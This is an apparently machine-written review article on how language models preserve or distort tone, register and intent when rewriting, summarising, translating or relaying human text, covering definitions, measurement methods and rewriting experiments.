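# Tone and register fidelity when language models rewrite, summarise or relay human speech

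## What counts as keeping a speaker's tone

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to an instruction, using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) note in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that more than a billion people now use such models, most often for help with writing. Much of that help starts from words someone has already written or spoken. A model tidies a draft email, condenses a meeting, translates a note to a landlord or passes a customer's complaint on to a company. In each case, the person's original words are the source, and the text the model makes from them is the output.

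Tone fidelity is the degree to which a model's output expresses the same affect, register and intent as the source. An output can get every fact right and still misrepresent the speaker. A model can keep one of these three qualities while losing another, so each needs its own definition.

### Register, affect, intent and politeness

Register is the variety of language that suits a situation, such as chatty, formal or academic. The same person might say "dad" at home and write "father" on a form. *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2025) includes pairs of sentences with the same content but very different styles. On a formality scale from 0 to 1, "uh, can i have more details pls?" scores 0.044 and "Could you provide more details, please?" scores 0.989. A dialect is a variety associated with the speaker's region or social group, whatever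 the situation. The boundary between the two is blurry, and linguists disagree about where to draw it.

Affect is the emotion a text or voice expresses, including both its kind (anger, grief, joy) and its strength. It can differ from what the writer or speaker feels. If a furious person wrote a calm letter, a faithful version of it would also be calm.

Intent is what the speaker is doing with the words, such as requesting, warning, joking or refusing. Philosophers call these actions speech acts, and they distinguish an utterance's content from its force, which is how the speaker wants the hearer to take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of someone on a crowded subway who says "You're standing on my foot." The content is a report about a foot, but the speaker's point is to make the other person move. The same content can also have different forces,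 so "You'll be more punctual in the future" can be a prediction, a command or a threat.

Politeness is part of tone. In Brown and Levinson's classic account, *Politeness* (1987), it is the effort speakers make to protect the hearer's "face", meaning the wish to be liked and the wish not to be imposed on. Positive politeness, such as compliments and shows of interest, serves the first wish, and negative politeness, such as hedges and indirect requests, serves the second. More politeness is not always better, and the kind matters. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, point out that distant, heavily hedged wording can come across as cold or insincere where people expect warmth, even when its literal content is fine.

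### One complaint, rewritten

Suppose a customer writes this to a phone company:

> This is the third time I've asked. Fix it or I'm cancelling.

The facts are that the customer has now asked three times, the fault remains, and the customer will cancel unless the company fixes it. The register is informal, and the affect is anger, expressed briefly. The first sentence literally counts the requests, but the customer intends it as a reproach (much like the remark about the foot) and the second as an ultimatum.

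Here is a flattened version:

> I have requested this fix three times and will cancel my service without it.

Flattening moves both strong and weak expressions toward the middle, so differences between speakers shrink. Suppose one customer writes angrily that this is their third request and they will cancel if the problem isn't fixed. Another writes, "Sorry to chase, third time asking I know! If you can't fix it I'll cancel, no hard feelings." The same flat sentence could report every fact in both messages. A support agent who saw only the two outputs would wrongly conclude that the customers were equally annoyed, and would have no reason to phone the angry one first.

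A softened version might run:

> Hi there! Just following up on my earlier requests. I'd really appreciate a fix when you get a chance, as otherwise I may have to think about cancelling.

The softened version mentions repeated requests but omits how many there were, and it turns a firm condition into a vague possibility. It also says "when you get a chance", though the customer never agreed to wait. The agent would conclude that there is time and that the customer hasn't decided anything. A more careful softening could keep all the facts and still change the tone: "This is my third request, and I'd be so grateful for a fix. Otherwise I'm afraid I'll have to cancel." The reproach is gone, and the ultimatum sounds like an apology.

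Softening means that models' outputs, as a group, are more positive, polite or hedged than their sources. Angry messages alone are not enough to distinguish softening from flattening, because both make an angry message milder. Rave reviews help distinguish them, because flattening would make a rave review less positive, whereas softening would leave it as positive or make it more so.

Dramatising means that the output adds or strengthens emotion that the source did not express:

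> I'm devastated. Three times I've begged you for help, and three times you've ignored me. Fix this now or I'm gone for good.

This version keeps all the original facts but adds new ones. The customer never mentioned begging or said that nobody replied. The agent might conclude that a colleague had ignored a person in distress and start an inquiry into someone who had answered twice, or might dismiss the customer as hysterical.

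Normalising, another kind of change, replaces dialect, informal or non-native features with standard, edited forms, and it can leave the speaker's anger unchanged. "This is the third occasion on which I have asked. Repair it, or I shall cancel" is about as angry as the original, but the recipient will picture a different person. Small features contribute a good deal to that picture. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of personal narratives that models have revised, notes that readers often take contractions, word choice and first-person reference as evidence of voice and lived experience. If outputs move toward one polished style regardless of how their sources were written, that style is the models' default register.

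### What fidelity requires in different tasks

Whether any of these changes is a failure depends on who asked for the output and who will read it.

When a model rewrites a text for its author, the author sees the result first and can throw it away. Often the author wants the tone to change. The customer may reread the complaint, decide it sounds childish and ask for something calmer. The test prompts in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) include "Make this nicer but keep the main point", "Adjust the tone to be more friendly" and "Increase the emotional stakes", the last of which is more or less a request for dramatising. A model that kept the original tone in reply to any of these would fail the task.

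Such a request still has limits. "This is my third request. Please fix the problem, or I will cancel" is calmer than the original and keeps the count, the demand and the ultimatum. The softened version above is also calmer, but it drops the ultimatum, which was the main point. An author who wants only the spelling corrected has not asked for any change of tone. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the norm among human copy editors as making small, targeted edits that preserve the author's voice.

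A summary usually goes to somebody who will never read the source. A manager who gets forty complaints summarised on one page cannot tell if the anger has been left out, and that anger may be what should decide whom to call. The summary can name the anger without sounding angry itself, as in "Furious customer, third request, will cancel without a fix." An example summary in *SAUCE* (2026), which proposes a way of scoring conversation summaries, similarly describes the tone as "a mixture of envy and gratitude". A summary can therefore keep the affect while dropping the register, as long as the reader learns how the person spoke.

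Translation replaces nearly every word, so comparing the wording can't show whether a translation keeps the speaker's tone. Havaldar and colleagues distinguish the style a speaker intends from the style a listener perceives. In their example, an American refers to her professor by his first name and means to be polite. A Japanese reader of the translated message finds it slightly impolite, because Japanese norms discourage using first names for professors. The literal translation loses her politeness, and a translator who wants to keep it has to change the form of address.

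Relaying means passing a message on in the speaker's place, and the listener will normally treat the output as what the speaker said. Human interpreters already do this work, and their professional rules are explicit about tone. Under the Indiana Courts' *Interpreter Code of Conduct and Procedure & Disciplinary Process* (2021), a court interpreter is "not to tone down, improve, summarize, or edit any statements". The interpreter must preserve slang and obscenity, and may not simplify a statement even for a listener who seems unable to follow it. Interpreters should convey the speaker's emotional emphasis without mimicking it, and they need not translate word for word where that would distort the meaning.

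Rules for American hospitals are similar. Under the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care's *National Standards of Practice* (2005), the interpreter "replicates the register, style, and tone of the speaker" and repeats everything, including what seems rude. Under the council's draft *Prompts and Examples*, which covers intent in more detail, interpreters should maintain the speaker's level of politeness and formality and include expressions of sadness, uncertainty, humour and irony. They should also interpret side comments and pleasantries, because these build rapport.

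These rules are arguably meant for courts and clinics, where a great deal may depend on a witness's or a patient's exact manner, and ordinary life seems to allow more freedom. A friend who carries messages between two quarrelling sisters, for example, may do well to leave out the insults. What seems to matter is whether the speaker chose the change, as she does when she asks for her message to be passed on gently. If she doesn't know about the change, neither she nor the recipient has chosen it, and the recipient may be deciding how to respond without seeing that she is angry.

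### Factual faithfulness is a different standard

Researchers on automatic summarisation have long studied a kind of error they call unfaithfulness, which mostly excludes tone. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained any stretch of text that the input document did not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document did not count as hallucinations. They studied BBC news articles, each with a one-sentence summary, and assumed that a summary uses the summariser's own words. That assumption is reasonable for news, because a one-sentence summary does not need to preserve the reporter's cadence.

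The same standard then applies to texts where the manner matters more. Under the annotation guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a summary sentence counts as factually consistent even if it omits details or replaces specific terms with broader ones, as long as it keeps the original meaning. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, used five language models to judge summaries one sentence at a time. Their prompt instructs the models to mark a sentence as unfaithful when in doubt, but it also includes the line "Stylistic paraphrasing is acceptable; only factual content matters."

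In the philosophers' terms, this kind of check covers content but not force. The flattened complaint would pass, and so would the careful softening that turned the ultimatum into an apology. The dramatised version would probably fail, because the source supports neither "begged" nor "ignored". Since the check flags only output that the source does not support, it can detect some added emotion but not lost emotion. Some measures do penalise omissions. *SAUCE*, for instance, pairs its faithfulness score with a coverage score. But lost anger lowers a coverage score only if the measure counts the anger as one of the details to cover.

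Softening a speaker's tone sometimes changes the facts too. "I may have to think about cancelling" makes the cancellation less certain than the customer made it, and a strict judge should mark that as an error. Zhang and colleagues report a similar case, in which a summary sentence stated that a city will provide a parcel of land for housing when the source contained only a recommendation. Human annotators had labelled that sentence faithful. This fits the paper's main result, that human labels often behave like an average over the parts of a text, so a text with one bad part can still be labelled faithful. A human label of "faithful" is therefore weak evidence that a change of tone left the facts intact.

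### Systematic shifts and the human comparison

A single softened email is very weak evidence of how models change tone, since a person could have written it just as easily. Tests need to cover many sources and several models to show whether the shifts are systematic and in which direction they run. Flattening, softening and dramatising would each change the same mild or happy text differently, so comparing the original with the model's version can help distinguish them.

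What a human editor would have done also matters. A human assistant asked to tidy up the complaint might well soften it, and nobody would call that a defect of assistants. Abdulhai and colleagues made a similar comparison using 86 student essays from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. The students had revised their own drafts after comments from an expert, and three models then revised the same drafts with the same comments. The comparison is therefore with what the writers chose to do with their own words, not with what a hired editor would do, and this is arguably the better standard when the question is whose voice the final text carries.

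## How tone and intent are measured

To compare the tone of a source with that of its output, researchers need a score or label for each. They count emotional words, train a classifier, turn the texts into lists of numbers, or ask a language model or a person. All of these methods make mistakes, and some of the mistakes look just like a flattening or softening of tone in the output.

### Emotion lexicons

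An emotion lexicon is a list of words labelled with emotions. A program looks up every word of a text in the list, counts the matches for each emotion, and usually divides each count by the number of words in the text. If two words in a fifty-word email have the label "anger", the email scores 4% for anger.

The NRC Emotion Lexicon, from the National Research Council Canada, links words to eight emotions, which *Crowdsourcing a Word-Emotion Association Lexicon* (2013) lists as joy, sadness, anger, fear, trust, disgust, surprise and anticipation. Online workers supplied the labels. Because a word such as "shark" has several meanings, they first chose its closest synonym, which steered them to one meaning, and then judged the emotions associated with that meaning. According to *Tracking Sentiment in Mail* (2013), the final lexicon has about 14,200 words and combines the emotions for all of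 a word's meanings in a single entry. A note about sharks at an aquarium could therefore be scored for emotions that workers associated with loan sharks.

Mohammad (2020), who helped create the lexicon, warns in *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons* against reading too much into such counts. The entries record associations, so "party" counts toward joy although it doesn't mean joy. Mohammad recommends making claims about the use of anger words rather than about anger, and advises against judging any single sentence by its words. For example, the anger in the complaint to the phone company comes from "third time" and the bare "or", neither of which is a word for anger. A plain count would also find anger in "I'm not angry at all."

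Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), another popular word counter, ignores how strongly a word expresses emotion. The version that *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) describes has 406 words for positive emotion and 499 for negative emotion, and it counts each as one hit. "The food here is exceptional" and "The food here is okay" therefore get the same score, so LIWC could miss the change if a model rewrote every rave review as a lukewarm one.

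### VADER

For VADER (Valence Aware Dictionary for sEntiment Reasoning), Hutto and Gilbert had ten people rate each of more than 9,000 words, emoticons and slang terms from −4 to +4. They kept about 7,500 entries in the final list. "Okay" scores 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

A few rules then adjust the word scores. In the version for a Python toolkit, *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader* (Hutto, Klein and colleagues), "very" adds 0.293 to a positive word, and a negation multiplies the score by −0.74, so "not good" comes to about −1.4. The word "but" halves the scores before it and increases those after it by half. Each exclamation mark, up to four, adds 0.292 to the strength of the total. The program finally squeezes this total, x, into a compound score between −1 and 1:

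compound = x / √(x² + 15)

Because of the squeezing, the compound score rises more slowly as the total grows. A total of 4 gives 0.72, 11 gives 0.94 and 22 gives 0.98. If a model dramatises a text that is already emotional, the score will barely move.

Length also affects the score, because x is a sum. A review that uses "good" five times has a total of 9.5 and a compound score of 0.93. A one-line summary that uses it once scores 0.44, though it may be just as warm for its length. A study that compared the two compound scores would find flattening even if there was none. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the scores would mostly avoid this problem.

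Punctuation also affects the score. "Great" scores 0.62 by itself and 0.72 with three exclamation marks, so an editor who only tidies the punctuation will seem to have reduced the writer's enthusiasm. That may be fair, since exclamation marks do express enthusiasm, but the score alone doesn't distinguish a change in punctuation from a change in what the writer said.

VADER works well for its original purpose. On tweets, its scores correlated at 0.88 with the average rating of twenty people, about as closely as one person's ratings did. But tweets are short, and both the saturation and the length effect get worse in longer texts.

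### Trained classifiers

A sentiment classifier labels a whole text as positive, neutral or negative, or gives it a score. Researchers usually make one by training an existing language model on thousands of texts that people have labelled, until its labels are close to theirs. The classifier takes word order and context into account, so it could detect the reproach in a phrase like "third time" if its training texts contained similar complaints.

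Classifiers for other aspects of tone work the same way. Havaldar and colleagues trained fourteen models, one for each combination of style and language in their data, to score politeness, intimacy or formality from 0 to 1. Native speakers labelled the training texts, so the Japanese politeness model scores texts by Japanese standards.

These models had a typical (root-mean-square) error on new texts of 0.157 for politeness, 0.183 for intimacy and 0.255 for formality. The politeness scores of native texts in Spanish, Japanese and Chinese had standard deviations of 0.20 to 0.23. A scorer that always gave the average would have an error of about that size, so the trained politeness models are a modest improvement on it.

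Scores from such models also tend to bunch toward the average, because a middling score risks the least error when the evidence is weak. If a study compared human labels for the sources with classifier scores for the outputs, the bunching alone would make the outputs look flatter in tone. Both sets of texts therefore need the same scorer. Even then, a scorer trained on casual human writing may be less accurate on outputs that are all in a language model's default register.

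Wiśniewski and Czudy (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, used classifiers to score how well small language models keep fine-grained emotions in translation. They used Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions such as remorse, curiosity and gratitude, and kept the 22 emotions with enough examples, dropping others such as grief and pride. They trained the classifiers on 29,544 comments and set aside 7,386 for testing. Translation models translated the test comments into another language and back into English, and the classifiers labelled the back-translated comments.

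The "affective drop" is a classifier's F1 score on the original comments minus its F1 score on the back-translated ones, averaged across five languages. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the classifier's labels that are right with the share of the true labels it finds. Here it is averaged over the emotions, with each counting equally. A drop near zero is supposed to mean that back-translation preserved the emotion.

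ModernBERT, the classifier with the smallest drops, had an F1 score of only 0.561 on the untouched comments. It scored 0.92 on gratitude but 0.29 on annoyance, and a classifier that rarely finds annoyance in the original can't detect much loss of it. The drop also depends on the classifier. For the same translations by one model, it was 2.9 percentage points with ModernBERT and 3.7 with the older BERT.

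Emotion labels also leave out register, and often strength. In one of the paper's examples, the model Gemma translated the same comment as "Good luck! Hang in there!" under one instruction and "Go get 'em, tiger! You got this!" under another. Both would plausibly get the same emotion label, but they differ enough in register that few people would send both to the same colleague.

### Embedding similarity

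An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common.

The score's main weakness is that it mixes content with style. The flattened complaint would probably score high just because it has the same facts as the original. Havaldar and colleagues name this as a limitation of their own translation method, which uses cosine similarity to choose example texts.

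Embeddings carry some information about style. In one set of politeness data, the average embeddings of polite and rude texts in the same language were 2.01 units apart, compared with 0.52 for random groups of texts. But polite texts in two different languages were even further apart, at 2.91. Distance alone therefore doesn't show whether the politeness, the language or the subject has changed.

### Language models as judges

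A researcher can also give a language model both texts and ask whether the tone or meaning has changed. This is cheap, and the instruction can define in detail what to look for. But model judges overlook small changes when all the surrounding text has changed too.

Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted a known change in each of 80 passages, such as "often" becoming "always" or "roughly" becoming "exactly". The rest of the passage stayed the same in one version, while in another a model reworded everything except the sentence with the planted change. A judge that checks whether the meaning is the same should reject both.

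Four judges (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.8 27B, GLM 5.3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B) wrongly approved the reworded version 23 to 60 percentage points more often. DeepSeek approved 12 of 73 passages when nothing else had changed and 60 of 77 after the rewording. In one case, it approved the passage with an explanation that described the shift from "often" to "always" as minor.

This matters for tone because softening often consists of such changes, like "I'm cancelling" becoming "I may cancel", inside a text the model has reworded throughout. When the instruction included a short checklist of features to compare, such as certainty, frequency and scope, the judges' false approvals fell by 24 to 76 points. With the checklist, three of the judges approved at most one altered passage each, though Gemma still approved 19 of 80.

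Kaliutau's test doesn't show how often the checklist makes a judge reject a harmless paraphrase, because the only acceptable version differed from the source just by a heading. Of the 24 rewrites Kaliutau reviewed, 20 may have contained further shifts in meaning, so it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from the wording alone. Any such shifts hardly excuse the judges, though, since they would have given them more reason to reject those passages.

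A model judge that works in one language may fail in another. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) compares a model judge's style ratings with human ratings in eight languages. In the least favourable set of results, the correlation was about zero in Czech and between 0.33 and 0.51 in the other seven languages. The correlations in other sets are much higher, but Czech has the lowest in every set.

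A model's assessment of its own output is not a substitute for human readers' judgment. In *Disentangling Emotion Understanding and Generation in Large Language Models*, Jafari, Lefever and Hoste (2026) had five models strip the emotion from transcripts of YouTube monologues and then put a named emotion back. Models that were better at recognising emotions were also better at recognising the one they had just tried to express, with an average correlation of 0.95 between the two scores. These scores correlated less strongly, at 0.73, with whether human readers perceived the intended emotion. Both figures are rough because the study tested only five models.

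### Human raters

Human readers disagree a lot about tone, though they seem like the natural standard because tone depends partly on how people take a text. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, five people chose one of seven emotions for each of 1,385 outputs. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was between 0.38 and 0.45, depending on the model that wrote the text.

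Agreement was lower, at 0.23 to 0.39, for the texts from which the models had removed the emotion. This is a problem for studies of flattening, which depend on such texts. The raters also knew they were reading neutralised versions of emotional sentences, so they may have looked for leftover emotion, or answered "neutral" because that was the expected result.

Scores also depend heavily on how a study counts near misses. Readers often confused joy with contentment, which Jafari and colleagues argue is a smaller error than confusing joy with disgust. Under a strict F1 score, GPT-4.1 got 0.72 for expressing the intended emotion. With partial credit based on the similarity of the emotions, it got 0.96, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 0.13 to 0.03. Partial credit is reasonable for comparing general emotional skill, but it is risky in a test of tone fidelity because a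 text that shifts from joy to contentment has been flattened.

Havaldar and colleagues found even lower agreement with a different task. Three bilingual raters for each language pair read 30 texts with two translations of each, and chose the translation that better preserved the style. The average correlation between two raters was 0.167 for politeness and 0.247 for formality. The two translations may have been very similar, so raters might have agreed more if they had scored one text at a time.

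Ratings can still be useful when raters agree little, because averaging partly cancels out their individual quirks. The Spearman–Brown formula from psychometrics estimates how much averaging improves reliability. If two raters correlate at 0.167, the average of three has a reliability of only about 0.38, and it takes about twenty raters to reach 0.8. Hutto and Gilbert used twenty for each tweet. Most studies of tone have far fewer, and Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *VakyArth*, had a single rater for each of four Indian languages, which leaves no way to measure agreement.

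### From scores to a measure of fidelity

Once every source and output has a score, a study has to combine them. Ideally, Havaldar and colleagues write, a translation would have exactly the same style score as its source. Since this rarely happens, they define the style alignment score A as the correlation between the two sets of scores:

A = r(style scores of the sources, style scores of the outputs)

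A is 1 when the outputs line up perfectly with the sources and about 0 when there is no relation.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, use labels instead. GPT-4o-mini labels each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the framing-change fraction φ is the share of summaries whose label differs from the source's:

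φ = (number of outputs with a different label from their source) / (number of outputs)

φ is easy to understand, but it counts a change from neutral to positive the same as one from positive to negative. It also doesn't capture changes within a label. Furious and mildly disappointed complaints are both labelled negative, so a model could make every furious complaint mildly disappointed and still have a φ of zero.

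Less obviously, the style alignment score can miss a narrowing in the range of tone. Suppose five messages have politeness scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and a model's versions score 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. Both sets rise in even steps, so the correlation is exactly 1, and the average is still 0.5. But the difference between the least and most polite messages has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.2.

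Fitting a straight line that predicts the output's score from the source's exposes the problem:

output = 0.375 + 0.25 × source

With perfect fidelity, the slope would be 1 and the intercept 0. A slope of 0.25 means that only a quarter of any difference between two speakers' scores remains in the outputs. On this line, a source that scored 0.5 would keep its score, and all other scores would move toward 0.5.

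Softening and dramatising give different lines, as these invented scores show.

| Change | Source scores | Output scores | Correlation | Slope | Intercept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening, on a politeness scale | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Softening, on a politeness scale | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 → 0.75 |
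| Dramatising, on a scale of emotional strength | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.30 → 0.60 |

In the softening example the slope is also below 1, because polite messages have little room to become more polite. Unlike flattening, though, softening makes even the politest message more polite. Dramatising can also produce a positive intercept, if the model adds emotion to texts that had none. To cover the gap in their measure, Havaldar and colleagues reported the spread of politeness scores separately. They saw translations moving toward neutral in that spread.

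### Noise and baselines

Even the slope can be misleading, because random scoring errors lower it. Suppose a model preserves politeness perfectly, the true politeness of the sources has a standard deviation of 0.20, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 0.15 (both figures are close to those in Havaldar and colleagues' data). The variance of the source scores is then 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.0625, and only 64% of it comes from real differences in politeness. The fitted slope will therefore be about 0.64 instead of 1.

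A very low tone score is often partly due to measurement error. The error in scoring the output is separate and usually less extreme, so the output's score tends to be closer to the average. For the same reason, a study that selects the angriest complaints by score and then scores their rewrites will measure less anger even if the rewrites are just as angry.

The correlation falls in the same way, so the highest achievable style alignment score is below 1. Havaldar and colleagues found a highest average of 0.58 for ordinary systems, which may be closer to that maximum than it looks. For politeness, the maximum can't be much lower than 0.70, because one of their own methods reached that score.

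Comparing the spread of the scores leads to the opposite mistake, because the errors widen both sets. If the outputs in the example kept only a quarter of the sources' true spread, the scores would have standard deviations of about 0.25 for the sources and 0.16 for the outputs, so the outputs would seem to have kept 63% of the spread.

Labels have the same problem. If a three-label classifier is right 90% of the time and its errors are split evenly between the two wrong labels, it will label the source and output differently in 18.5% of pairs even when no output has changed in tone. This assumes that its errors on the two texts are independent. Real errors are probably less independent, since an odd phrase that appears in both texts may cause the same error twice. Still, a framing-change fraction of 15 or 20% means little unless the study also reports what the figure would be without any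 change.

A study can score the same sources twice, with different raters, and use the difference as a baseline for judging changes in tone. This doesn't work for a classifier that always gives the same text the same score. In that case, the study needs paraphrases that change the words but not the tone. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) includes instructions for writing such paraphrases, which require new wording in every clause but the same politeness, directness and certainty. If a model writes them, people need to check the results, since it may change the tone even when instructed to preserve it.

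Human revisions, such as the student essays that Abdulhai and colleagues used, show whether people would have made the same change as the model. A study that also had a baseline for scoring error could distinguish between that error, the ordinary effects of editing, and effects specific to models.

Few studies of tone check for scoring error as carefully as Zhang and colleagues did in their work on factual faithfulness. Errors by their model judges could alone have produced the pattern they were looking for, so they worked out how large the errors could be before the result became unreliable. They had an annotator label 492 sentences without seeing the judges' answers, and confirmed that the errors of all five judges were below that limit.

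### Standard translation metrics

Havaldar and colleagues tested whether two automatic scores for translation quality also cover tone. Neither score needs a human reference translation. GEMBA prompts a language model to grade the translation, and CometKiwi is a model trained to predict human quality ratings.

For GPT-4's translations, the translation-quality metrics GEMBA and CometKiwi correlated with each other at 0.70 across language pairs. GEMBA's correlation with style alignment was 0.24 and CometKiwi's was −0.22, and neither was statistically significant. Across all six systems, the metrics' correlations with style alignment were either negative or not statistically significant. When a new prompting method raised GPT-4's politeness alignment from 0.53 to 0.70, its CometKiwi score fell from 0.78 to 0.77 and its GEMBA score stayed at about 95 out of 100.

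Style alignment is a noisy measure, which would weaken any correlation with it, but noise doesn't explain why both metrics did not change when alignment rose by a large amount. Singh and colleagues found a related failure in COMET, a metric that compares translations with human ones. It often gave good scores to fluent English translations that had lost what the speaker implied.

### Testing intent

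A test of intent should measure how forceful a request is, as well as whether the output still makes one. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) explains that a request and a command both aim to get the hearer to act but differ in force, which grows the more the speaker insists. If a model softens a complaint but keeps the request for a repair, a test with the single label "request" would pass the output. A useful test needs finer labels or a rating of strength, preferably both.

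*DRInQ* (2026), which concerns what questions imply in conversation, has a set of labels that could be used to measure intent. It sorts 23 verbs into four classes. Directives try to get the hearer to do something (order, request, advise), assertives describe how things are, commissives commit the speaker to something, and expressives convey a feeling or attitude. The verbs are more useful than the classes here, because a rewrite that turns an order into advice changes the verb but not the class.

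Singh and colleagues come close to a direct test of whether translation keeps a speaker's intent. Native speakers wrote 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, many of them not meant literally. A Hindi speaker who answers an invitation with "dekhte hain, try karungi" ("Let's see, I'll try") is politely declining, but a word-for-word English version will sound like a likely yes. In the translation part, raters scored from 1 to 5 how well the English kept the intended meaning, separately from its fluency. A score of 3 doesn't show whether the refusal became an acceptance or only a blunter refusal.

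Another approach is to label the wording that carries intent. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) does this for work emails translated from English into Japanese, with categories such as words that intensify a request and "supportive moves", which are remarks added to make a request easier to accept. Thanks given to a supervisor in advance for agreeing remained under a plain translation prompt but disappeared under more refined prompts, and the Japanese versions added opening apologies. This method shows what changed, but can't by itself establish whether the supervisor would take the email as the same request, made with the same firmness. In translation, different wording may be what preserves the intent.

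Sarcasm is hard to measure because the literal words suggest the wrong meaning. *Reading with Intent* (2025) describes a system that turns sarcastic text into neutral text and back again, and uses people and automatic measures to judge whether the restored emotion is recognisably the original. It scores factual content separately, which is sensible because a text can regain its sarcasm but lose a fact.

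A more direct test would give the source to one group of readers and the output to another. Each reader would choose the verb that best describes what the writer is doing, rate how firmly the writer means it, and say whether any of the text is sarcastic. For the complaint, they could also say what they expect the customer to do if nothing happens. The groups have to be separate because someone who has just read the angry original will find traces of anger in the polite version. Readers of the same text also disagree, so a third group should read the source to show how much disagreement is normal.

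### What a test should report

At a minimum, a test of tone fidelity should report:

- the models and the exact instructions, since "fix the spelling" and "make this nicer" permit very different changes
- scores for sources and outputs from the same instrument, and how often that instrument is wrong on texts like the outputs
- the change in the average, the slope and the spread, as well as any correlation or share of changed labels, with separate results for mild and strong sources
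- the same figures for a baseline, either texts whose tone should not have changed or revisions by people
- how many people rated each text, how well they agreed, and whether they knew which texts came from a model
- for summaries, translations and relayed messages, whether readers who see only the output identify the same intent, at the same strength, as readers of the source

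## Rewriting experiments: the same text before and after

The most direct test of tone fidelity is to give a model a finished text, ask for a rewrite and compare the two. Because each rewrite is compared with its own source, a consistent difference across many texts must come from the model and the instruction. The test can't show whether the writer would have accepted the rewrite or whether a reader would notice the change.

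### Personal stories

For *Voice Under Revision*, Tom van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 first-person stories in March 2026. The stories averaged 244 words and included oral history transcripts, Reddit posts and written recollections. Each model rewrote every story under three prompts, which made 2,700 rewrites. One prompt asked the model to "improve" the story while preserving its meaning, another just asked for a rewrite, and the third asked for an improvement that preserved "the author's voice and emotional tone".

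Van Nuenen chose 13 features that researchers use to describe style, such as the share of function words ("the", "of", "and"), the variety of vocabulary, punctuation and contractions. Under the "improve" prompt, each feature moved in the same direction for all three models. Contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%. Words became 8.5% longer, one measure of vocabulary diversity rose by 53%, and emotion words increased by 14%. The typical story went from 8 commas to 13, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

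The table gives the size of the changes as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Each figure is an average across the 13 features, ignoring whether each feature rose or fell.

| Model | "Improve" | "Rewrite" | "Improve" while preserving voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
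| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |
| Average | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 |

The plain request for a rewrite had about the same effect as the request to "improve" the text, so that word is clearly not the cause. The results also depend little on chance. When van Nuenen repeated the test on 50 stories with more and less randomness in the models' word choices, the pattern of changes was nearly identical. However, the averages are better for ranking the models than as absolute quantities, because they mix two versions of Cohen's d. The version used for contractions, pronouns and emotion words divides by the standard deviation of the changes, while the version used for stylistic features divides by the standard deviation of the texts.

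One story is about a breakup. This is how its writer describes the aftermath, followed by GPT-5.4's "improved" version:

> I'm so lost and hurt and I can't stop crying.

> I feel so lost and hurt, and I cannot stop crying.

The rewrite keeps every emotional word, and an emotion classifier would probably give both sentences the same label. But few people who are crying say "cannot", and the new comma puts a pause in a sentence that had none. The change is mostly in register, and it makes the grief sound more composed.

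Normalising can also affect intent. In one of the oral histories, an insurance executive tells listeners to "try to go toward an area where you can have a broad perspective". Gemini's version reads "I always advise seeking out roles that offer a broad perspective." The rewrite turns direct advice into a description of what the speaker always advises.

Van Nuenen also looked at how close the narrator is to the events. In the rewrites, clauses with verbs of action or perception became rarer (d = −0.31), while phrases like "looking back" and "I now realize" became more common (0.49). Abstract nouns such as "situation" increased (0.58), and words such as "because" decreased (−0.47). The narrator of a typical rewrite is a little further from the events and has already made sense of them. This changes the emotion conveyed, because someone who is still confused about a loss is in a different state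 from someone who has learned from it.

The drop in "because" should be read cautiously, since Van Nuenen counted such words per sentence. A model that splits every sentence in two would halve the rate without removing any reasons. Claude's rewrites averaged nine more sentences than their sources. The other two models merged sentences, which raises the rate, so splitting can't explain their drop.

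### Evidence for a default register

Van Nuenen reports that contractions fell sharply in the oral histories (d = −1.15) but rose slightly in the written recollections, which were more formal and had the fewest contractions to begin with. We would expect this pattern if rewriting moved texts toward a default level of formality. If it only made texts more formal, contractions would have fallen in both sets.

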